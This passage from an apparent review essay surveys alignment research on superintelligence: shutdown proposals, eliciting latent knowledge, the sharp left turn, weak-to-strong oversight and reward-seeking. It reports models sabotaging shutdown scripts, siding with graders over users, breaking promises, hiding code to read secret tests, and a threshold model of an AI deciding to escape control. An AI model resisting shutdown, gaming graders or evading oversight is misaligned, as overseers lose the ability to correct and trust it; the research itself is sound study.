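The philosopher David Thorstad objects to how much neutral agents give up. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the coin-collecting score counts only the coins available in the game length the agent chose. Suppose a long game offers 1,000 coins and a short one offers a single coin. An ordinary agent collects 1,000 and a perfectly neutral one averages about 500, yet both get full marks. Thornley argues that agents outside training will almost always face choices in which every length remains possible, so they won't choose at random and can still make long-term investments. But Thornley's own example of theft, in which the agent gives up $97 of an expected $100, suggests that agents can lose a lot there too.

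### Putting obedience first

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent several objectives in order of priority. Nayebi first proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down, rewire its own reward, or reach states that people consider catastrophic but that score well on its reward.

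He then replaces the single reward with five. The agent should wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task, in that order of priority. The weights on these objectives are far enough apart that a gain on the task can't outweigh a failure on the others. For example, if acting without approval loses the agent 100 points, a task worth 10 can't justify it. In a one-round game, an agent that maximises the weighted total meets all the requirements that apply.

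Real agents act over many rounds and learn their objectives imperfectly. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of failure in this case, but the conditions are much more restrictive than his description of the framework as "implementable" suggests. Let γ be the value to the agent of one unit of reward in the next round, compared with one unit now. The theorem requires every safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the last weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward). One of those margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight because each of the first three weights is larger than the fourth. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9.

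An agent that values the next round at less than a ninth of the present one barely plans ahead. For such an agent, the upper bound on the chance of failure also contains a factor that exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so even tiny errors in learning would make the guarantee useless.

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the requirements. He constructs an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running, and there is no general method for telling whether an arbitrary program will stop. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is still feasible, and someone might still prove that a particular agent is safe if its designers had made it easy to analyse.

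Nayebi thinks the remaining task is the ordinary machine-learning problem of teaching a network accurate versions of the five objectives. This seems too optimistic, because an agent that maximises a learned measure of truthfulness has a reason to look for statements that pass the measure and still mislead people. Soares and colleagues had the same fear about penalties.

Other recent proposals change the goal itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for turning a goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. It defines a goal as corrigible if the agent would never act differently after learning that updates sent through approved channels would leave the goal unchanged.

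*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting down. The AI is confined inside two boxes, and if it breaks out of the weaker inner box, it can press its own off button. It should therefore switch itself off, warning its developers, before it can break out of the outer box. The paper's attempted safety theorem assumes that the AI's capabilities don't jump past this warning stage and that it really does pursue shutdown. Even if both assumptions hold, people might ignore the warning.

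Thorstad doubts that the theorems show any special difficulty in the most important case, where continuing would cause a catastrophe. In the worked example, the operators' wish to stop the agent gives it no new information, but an urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the operators press the button only when finishing the task would do harm that the agent itself rates at −30. Disabling the button is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) − 0.1 = −10.1, while leaving it alone is still worth 5. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on a similar idea, treating a shutdown command as part of what a person communicates to an AI that aims to satisfy that person's preferences.

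Soares and colleagues had already considered agents that learn what people want. They imagined one whose programmers had told it to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. It would accept evidence about whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The main question is therefore whether an agent with flawed goals would still care enough about the right thing to heed a warning. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't settle this, but he doesn't show that such an agent would heed one.

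### Reasoning about unfinished mathematics

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* gives the example of someone who knows a programming language and a program's code but not the program's output. The output follows from the code, so the standard rules give any claim about it a probability of 1 or 0, which is no help to someone who hasn't run the program. MIRI thought the lack of a better theory might be the largest obstacle to a formal understanding of highly reliable agents.

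*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, proposes a standard for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The paper describes a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets the prices, and the price of a share is the probability it gives to that statement. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The traders are reasonably fast programs that can buy or sell any share at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

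Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and give an algorithm for one. Each day it combines the strategies of a growing number of traders, each limited by a budget, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

Several kinds of good reasoning follow from this condition. Suppose a program prints only even numbers, but each output takes years to compute. If the reasoner kept giving each new output a 50% chance of being even, a trader that had noticed the pattern could buy shares in that prediction every day and get rich. The prices must therefore approach $1 long before anyone has computed the outputs. The distant digits of π seem to have no pattern that a fast program can exploit, so the reasoner gives any particular digit about a 10% chance of being a 7. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, without the paradoxes that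 self-reference often causes.

None of this has led to an alignment method. The theorem describes long-run behaviour and guarantees little about the quality of the prices on any given day, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The theorem also concerns beliefs rather than aims, so a logical inductor would be as useful to an agent with harmful aims as to one with good aims. Even an agent with good aims has to work out what would happen if it took actions it won't in fact take, and accurate beliefs about mathematics don't settle how to do that.

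MIRI described its purpose in 2018 as "deconfusion", which means getting to where people can discuss a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Its example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now learn to handle. MIRI said that logical inductors gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer. The theorem is a success by this standard, though it has done little so far to make any AI safer. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

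### Finding out what a model knows

Soares and Fallenstein divided a formal understanding of a system into two parts: knowing exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve, and knowing why this particular system solves it. They thought theorists could start on the first part at once, while the second had to wait for practical designs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on something closer to the second part, because it starts from neural networks that have learned things nobody programmed into them.

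Its first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may well represent the theft somewhere in its network, but the people watching see only a diamond. The problem is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the network and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

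One possible reporter translates the information in the network into answers. Another predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. The two agree on every example where people can find out the truth, so developers can't tell from training on those examples which one they have. The reporters disagree only when the footage misleads people, which is when developers need the first kind.

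ARC worked by proposing a method for training the reporter, describing a case in which it would fail, and then trying to fix the method. In early 2022 the group also offered prizes for ideas from the public. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but no proposal solved the problem in the worst case.

Experiments have been more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They fitted simple statistical classifiers, called probes, to the models' internal activity. On a standard measure of how well a method separates true statements from false ones, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to fit it. So a network can contain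 the right answer in a readable form while giving the wrong one. But the researchers had introduced the mistakes themselves, and nothing in the training encouraged the models to conceal the right answer from a probe.

ARC later studied how to formally explain why a network behaves well on ordinary inputs. With such an explanation, researchers could check whether the network produced a new output for the same reason. In the vault example, the camera usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If someone put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the footage would look the same, but for a different reason.

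Full mathematical proofs are too demanding for large networks, so in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu look for rules for a looser kind of argument, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. Mathematicians already argue this way about twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A number near n has about a 1/ln n chance of being prime, so they first guess that n and n + 2 have about a 1/(ln n)² chance of both being prime. They then correct the guess for known relations, such as that n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not find a general algorithm that does this for any quantity.

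Other researchers have used actual proofs on very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that they had trained to find the largest number in a list. A proof that tries every input is long but requires no understanding of how the network works. The shorter proofs required more of that understanding, which supports ARC's idea that a good explanation is one that makes a short argument possible.

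A test of ARC's own approach had a mixed result. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to turn up in random tests, because a dangerous act might occur once in a billion uses. On small transformers, methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did better than random testing, but methods that searched for the inputs most likely to cause the output did better still.

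By late 2025, ARC had adopted the more modest goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, using the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of small networks, as a challenge to people who want to explain networks completely. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas leading language models have hundreds of billions or more.

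### Contact with real systems

Critics often object that this theory has no connection to real AI, and the specialists have conceded much of this. MIRI guessed in 2018 that most outsiders would see its newer research as "of academic interest but of no practical interest", and admitted that people had to judge its progress mostly through abstract arguments. Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that their framework for the shutdown problem would look nothing like the one that eventually worked. Outsiders therefore have little basis for assessing the work except the researchers' own judgement of what counts as progress.

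The experiments by Cullen and colleagues are the best reply so far. A philosopher's observation about an assumption in some theorems led to a reward rule that an engineer would ordinarily have had no reason to try. The rule changed how a language model behaved, though so far the change amounts to little more than choosing at random.

Researchers have also tested whether real models resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the script and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found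 that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply.

These results fit the theory in one respect, since the models had a task to finish and had not been programmed to preserve themselves. They fit it badly in another, because if a model were maximising a fixed score, like the agent in the worked example, a polite sentence in its instructions would not change what it had to gain by staying on. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the thirteen models complied. None of these tests covers the failure that Soares and colleagues found hardest to remove. An experimenter could look for it by giving a trained agent a button that decays and seeing whether the agent spends resources maintaining it.

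## Do safety results on today's systems carry over to a superintelligence?

If steady improvements to ordinary safety work would eventually make a superintelligence safe, then superintelligence alignment is not a distinct problem and needs no specialists. Nobody can test this directly because no superintelligence exists, so researchers draw analogies with other kinds of engineering and with evolution, and run experiments in which a small model or a poorly informed person stands in for humanity.

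The specialists fear a failure that nobody notices, in which every test looks fine until the system is too capable to correct. This is a stronger claim than saying that methods will need updating. Ordinary engineering copes well with failures that people notice. Suppose people catch a coding model's mistakes by reading its code. When the code becomes too long to read, they notice the difficulty and bring in another model to help.

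### Rockets, space probes and computer security

In his 2017 talk at Google, Soares compared the problem to three other kinds of engineering.

Rockets and aeroplanes depend on the same materials science and aerodynamics, yet a rocket is far more likely to explode than an aeroplane is to crash. Rockets undergo more stress, so small faults do more damage. Soares expected small faults to do more damage in general AI too. Once a system takes into account how its own actions affect its goals and its picture of the world, a slight inaccuracy can do more harm, including deception.

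This comparison shows that two technologies can share their basic science and still need different safety methods, which supports having specialists. But engineers made rockets more reliable largely by launching them and fixing what made some of them explode, so the comparison doesn't support having specialists do most of their work before the first launch.

Soares favours working early because a superintelligence may be like a space probe, which engineers can update only if its antenna, receiver and update code all work. According to Soares, NASA sometimes has three teams write the same program separately, and the probe follows the majority. If each program errs once in a hundred decisions, and the errors are independent, the majority errs about once in 3,400.

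Today's AI systems are not much like probes, because developers retrain and withdraw them after release (though nobody can recall a model whose files the public has downloaded). The comparison applies only to a system that can prevent its own correction and has a reason to. Research on the shutdown problem tries to rule out this failure. Developers also release a series of increasingly capable systems, so the comparison holds only if working on the last system they can correct teaches them too little about the first one they can't. NASA's remedy may not help much, because three models trained on the same data will tend to make the same mistakes.

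Soares compares the problem to computer security, where a program may contain a dozen flaws that are harmless in normal use until an intelligent attacker finds and combines them. He argues that any powerful search for high-scoring plans similarly tends to end up in strange, extreme cases that the designers never pictured. His argument doesn't assume that an AI will be hostile.

Suppose one plan in a million exploits a gap in the objective. A tester who tries a thousand random plans has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. A planner that compares ten million plans will find about ten, and it will choose one of them if they score highest.

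This comparison is the most informative of the three because it shows why good behaviour on average is weak evidence about the plans a strong optimiser will pick. It is also the least helpful to the case for a separate specialism, because researchers can already study the problem in present models, which exploit gaps in their objectives by, for example, tampering with the tests their code is supposed to pass. But researchers can't yet study whether their fixes will hold against a much stronger optimiser.

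### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond the conditions of its training, so that it can master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects that its good behaviour will not extend as far, and calls the moment when this happens a "sharp left turn".

He reasons that thinking well is much the same in every domain. A system that learns to check its beliefs against evidence in one task benefits from the same habit in the next, and false beliefs make its plans fail whatever its goals are. Nothing similar corrects the goals themselves, because two systems can have the same accurate picture of the world but quite different goals, and both do well in training as long as those goals lead to the same actions there.

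Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives its operators describe in English, lets them remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and answers moral questions well. The operators conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities improve rapidly outside its training. It still thinks accurately, but it no longer lets its operators shut it down, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

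Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but they evolved to like food and sex rather than to want descendants. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, thinks natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed conclusions. He replaces that analogy with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs people 100,000 years ago. Ev gives them a capacity to learn and a set of drives, such as a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. The drives still work as designed, but people have used what they learned to build a world she didn't design them for.

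Other writers think Ev should be fairly pleased, because there are still many people and most still want children. Ev also never checked on her creations in those 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch an AI while it works and retrain it.

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope have argued, contrary to Soares, that alignment generalises further than capability. As Byrnes summarises their view, people usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly plague can still be firmly against making one. If an AI learns this preference from people, it also applies to plagues that nobody yet knows how to make. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI has a robust motive to do what people want, one that survives repeated changes in its ideas and options. He traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. Optimists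 tend to imagine people involved at nearly every step, while pessimists imagine AI working alone for long periods. If he is right, whether safety results carry over depends partly on how companies choose to use their systems.

A reader who commented on Soares's post raised a different doubt, that scientific skill and the single-minded pursuit of goals could have a common root and still emerge far apart in time. The reader compared them to matter and energy, which are fundamentally the same thing. Creating even a small pile of matter takes an enormous amount of energy, so someone before the industrial revolution would have been wrong to predict that people who mastered energy would soon create matter in bulk.

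Soares admitted that his theory is hard to test in advance. He wrote that he would learn very little from a model's skill at answering moral questions. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI that passed certain capability thresholds without a left turn, but he could not say what those thresholds were.

AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures, and they still mostly follow instructions. This counts somewhat against Soares, though mathematics may be a special case. Byrnes points out that proof-checking software gives an AI perfect feedback on formal mathematics, and nothing comparable exists for military strategy or running a business. He expects the dangerous change to come when AI can judge for itself which new ideas make sense in any field, and keep building on them.

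### The case for continuity

In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano gave a reason to work with existing methods. People might build human-level AI by scaling up techniques they already had, without any deep new insight into intelligence. If so, researchers could study the right kind of system immediately, and the work would be urgent because the AI might arrive with little warning. In 2016 this route to human-level AI was one possibility among several, but the development of large neural networks since then has made it look very likely.

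Christiano's argument shows that today's systems are worth studying, but it doesn't show that whatever makes them safe will also make more capable systems safe. He wanted methods that would keep working as the underlying learning algorithms improved, and his Alignment Research Center takes a worst-case approach out of worry that many methods won't.

*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) describes an "organic continuum" between present and long-term safety problems. One example is a medical system that recommends treatments doctors can't understand. Such a system could do serious harm if patients don't respond as it predicted, and making its reasoning intelligible would help now as well as later. The paper also proposes checking the psychological research on human values, since a system that starts with a more accurate idea of people's values needs fewer examples to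 learn the rest.

This shows that the topics overlap, so a researcher can work on both. But problems in the same subject can need different solutions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), by Sarma and Hay, two of the same researchers, recommends connecting algebra software to theorem provers, which could catch its mistakes. For example, a program that simplifies √(x²) to x is wrong for every negative x. Sarma and Hay worry that a larger AI system containing such software could exploit its flaws to manipulate a user. Yet they also say that superintelligence raises "entirely new issues that have no context in contemporary research".

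In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly assume that general capability won't jump sharply when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If progress is continuous in this sense, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of systems and discover flawed assumptions as they begin to matter. Continuous progress could still be fast. If AI speeds up AI research, the inputs could grow so quickly that large gains in capability take only months.

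Their plan, the most detailed one based on continuity, covers systems up to "exceptional AGI", which performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves superintelligence to later work, so it mostly doesn't address the problem the specialists study.

Capability can also rise smoothly while behaviour changes suddenly. Suppose a system with bad goals has a probability p of success if it tries to escape its developers' control. It gains G if it succeeds and loses L if they catch it. Trying is worthwhile when

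p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

If G and L are equal, the threshold is 50%. The system behaves perfectly whether its chance of escaping successfully is 1% or 49%, but at 51% it tries to escape. Developers who plotted its behaviour against its capability would see a flat line up to that point.

Many existing models misbehave even when they have little to gain and are likely to be caught, which gives their developers some warning. But judging when cheating will work is itself a capability, so these warnings may become rarer as models improve.

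### Weak overseers and strong systems

Researchers can study the gap between overseer and system by using a weak model in place of people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then compared the strong model with a copy trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

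(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the fully trained strong model scores 90%, and the strong model trained on the weak model's labels scores 84%, the share of the gap recovered is 24/30, or 80%.

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2, which is several years older. This required an extra training rule that rewarded the strong model for being confident in its own answers. On chess puzzles, strong models with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the strong model usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This result matters most for alignment, because developers use such predictions to train their models.

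Burns and colleagues also described how their setup makes the method look better than it is. GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of human text about these tasks, so the weak labels may only have drawn out what it had already learned. No such text will exist for abilities that people lack. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's.

Later results are mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters' advantage over the judges came from having read the story, not from being more intelligent.

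*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that a strong model can behave well on what its weak supervisor understands and badly on what it doesn't. The problem got worse as the gap in strength between the two widened, though adding a supervisor of intermediate strength helped somewhat.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight deteriorates. They treated it as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and rated both players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A 400-point advantage means that the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. They then considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. With the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of successful oversight across a total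 gap of 400 points:

| Contest | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated wargame | 9.4% |

The overseer's chances fall further as the capability gap grows. These figures are the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to extend current oversight without new ideas, because the overseer wins only about half the time even in the best contest. However, the players were language models instructed to win, so the results describe a system that is already trying to defeat its overseer and don't measure how likely a system is to try. The overseer's chances also differ fivefold between tasks, which suggests that designing better contests could matter as much as stronger overseers.

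### Learning to please the grader

What a system would try to do depends on the goals it learned in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts. A model can score well because its goal is to do what its developers intend, or because it works out what the grader will reward. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell these two kinds of model apart by watching their behaviour.

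In one test, an OpenAI model revealed that it was trying to satisfy a grader instead of the user. The user asked for a random odd number, but some stray text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number, and answered 4.

Models don't always reveal their reasoning, and one that recognises a test may give the answer it predicts the testers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model to change what they believed. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that graders reward a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite, while the other read the reverse. Both copies were then asked to write code.

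The measure is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 points shows how far the model follows the grader when the grader and the users disagree. The gap would be zero for a model that followed neither, and negative for one that followed the users.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leaders, the gap changed comparatively little.

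They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finished work and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want finished work.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finished work | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
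|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is less surprising than it looks, because the late model broke its promise about that often before reading any of the documents. The 9% is more troubling, because the model kept its promises when it believed honesty would be rewarded. An honest record under a grader that rewards honesty is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave without such a grader. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

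Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. The gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rose from 33 points to 86 after another group trained it to cheat for reward. The gap changed far less for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched that group's view that this model had learned the habit less thoroughly.

The result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning needn't make every model a reward-seeker, and that the details of training matter.

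Other researchers are trying to work out which details. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose an AI gets 1,000 practice rounds. If they all involve one kind of task, a habit that suits only that task can be reinforced in all 1,000. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, each specialised habit can be reinforced in only ten rounds, while a strategy that works everywhere, such as guessing what the grader will reward, can still be reinforced in all of them. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

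In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a more general framework. It breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it. The framework also predicts that greater variety in training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. This complicates the usual advice to train on a wider range of situations so that good behaviour generalises.

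Sincerely trying to do what people want also works across many tasks. It scores as well as reward-seeking when the grader is accurate, and scores lower only when the grader can be fooled. Graders will presumably be easier to fool when they judge work that people can't evaluate, so training may favour reward-seeking most strongly in the systems where it does the most harm.

The best recent evidence that good traits generalise comes from training them directly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility improved its models' results on a range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The improvement extended to subjects outside the training and held up when prompts pushed the model to adopt a bad persona. The effect was much weaker on two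 other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or they had less room to improve. Higher scores on alignment tests could also come from a model learning to recognise what alignment graders reward.

### Good behaviour on tasks that people can check

Current models differ in how often they cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation group METR. The model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests, and METR detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

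A model with a much lower recorded rate of cheating would be better to use, but we couldn't tell from its record how a superintelligence would behave, because testers count only the cheating they recognise. A recorded rate of 1% could mean that the model cheats in 1% of runs and testers catch every case, or that it cheats in 10% of runs and they catch a tenth of the cases. The first is far more plausible on tasks that people understand well, but on tasks beyond human understanding, testers would have no independent way to tell which was true.

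A model also has very little to gain in such tests. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks people who doubt that a superintelligence could disempower humanity how worried they would be about its motives if it could. No present model can disempower humanity, so there is no record of a model that could have done so and declined.

### What would count as evidence

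The case for continuity would be stronger if researchers predicted how well a safety method would work on the next few generations of models, and the predictions held as the capability gap between overseer and system grew. In the oversight contests so far, success rates fall steeply as that gap grows. It would be striking if a method's success rate stayed flat as the gap widened by several hundred Elo points, particularly on tasks such as finding hidden backdoors. It would also help if more capable models were less inclined to side with the grader, including when the grader was wrong. Soares's argument would be much weaker if AI learned to do original work in many fields without proof checkers or close supervision, and remained easy to correct.

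Evidence that safety results stop carrying over as systems improve would be a model that passed every test its developers knew how to run, became more capable, and then began to deceive them or resist correction in ways nothing in the test results had suggested. Frequent, clumsy cheating by today's models is weaker evidence, because developers can see it and train against it. It would become more worrying if that training mainly taught models to cheat only when nobody could tell.

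Researchers could look for the break without giving a model any real power. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other tendencies that a model might hide if it recognised a test. One copy of a model could read documents saying that its developers can still retrain it and shut it down, and another could read that they no longer can. If both copies behaved alike, and kept doing so in each more capable generation, the case for continuity would be much stronger. If the second copy behaved worse, and the difference grew with capability, researchers would have the early warning that Soares doubted anyone would get. The experiment works only if the model believes the documents. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign that their models doubted the documents they read, but a much more capable model might.

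## If nobody specialised, would the problem be solved in time anyway?

AI companies would work on making their products behave as intended even if nobody specialised in aligning superintelligence. If that work will eventually cover the hardest cases, specialists are unnecessary. They are also unnecessary for now if researchers can safely wait until superintelligent systems are closer and the problem is clearer.

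### What companies have reason to fix

A company that cares only about profit repairs a fault when leaving it alone would cost more than the repair. Suppose a fault will lose $10 million in sales if customers notice it, and the repair costs $1 million. The repair pays if customers have more than a 10% chance of noticing. Someone will eventually notice if a chatbot invents court cases, so its maker has good reason to fix it. If customers can't detect a fault, even a cheap repair would lose the company money.

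Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has argued that industry will solve much of alignment because companies need it to sell their products. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he gives the example of a car that learned to drive on dry roads and then meets rain. Nobody can sell such a car unless it copes or pulls over, so he sees no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon will neglect research on this problem. He also expects industry to keep researching how to make an AI do what one person or institution wants, because customers pay for that.

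Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), scored ten fields on how much new work in them would help to prevent risks as bad as human extinction, and on how neglected they were. He calls the scores "entirely subjective". Six of the fields, scored out of ten, are:

| Research field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
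|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Making a model's reasoning understandable | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Combining many people's wishes into one decision | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The theory of agents is the field closest to MIRI's work, and Critch guessed that about half of the world's progress in it happened at MIRI. He expected it to remain the most neglected of the ten fields on his list, so he wasn't predicting that industry would take it over. He gave it a low score for direct help but thought none of the others did more to expose faulty assumptions.

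Critch worries mainly about what happens once companies know how to align a single system. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) expect that when one owner can delegate effectively to a powerful AI, others will soon demand a share in it or build their own, leaving many powerful systems working for rival owners. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading programs of competing firms interacted to produce a sudden stock-market crash. No single company is held responsible for such a failure, so none has much reason to prevent it. Critch would rather see people work on preventing these failures.

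He is probably right about alignment that customers can check. But a company earns money when its AI appears to do what customers want, and when nobody can judge the work, an AI can appear to do this without doing it. OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training, and a paying customer is also a kind of grader. Critch and Krueger themselves warn that methods which work on present systems and fail on stronger ones "could yield a false sense of security". The commercial incentive therefore ends roughly where superintelligence alignment begins. Companies do study some faults that customers haven't noticed, as OpenAI did when it took part in the o3 research, but largely because they employ people who specialise in such faults.

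The incentive is also too small when the possible harm is enormous. Krueger imagines a system that would earn a company a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If the company is worth a trillion dollars, that chance costs it an expected $1 million, a thousandth of what it stands to gain. Among eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

### Which safety scores rise by themselves

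If nobody specialised, models would still become more capable, and some safety problems may shrink as they do. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which ones, using 26 chat models of the time. The researchers calculated one capability score per model from its results on 12 ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics problems and common-sense reasoning. Of the possible weighted combinations of these results, they used the one that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

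They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Each safety benchmark is scored so that higher means safer.

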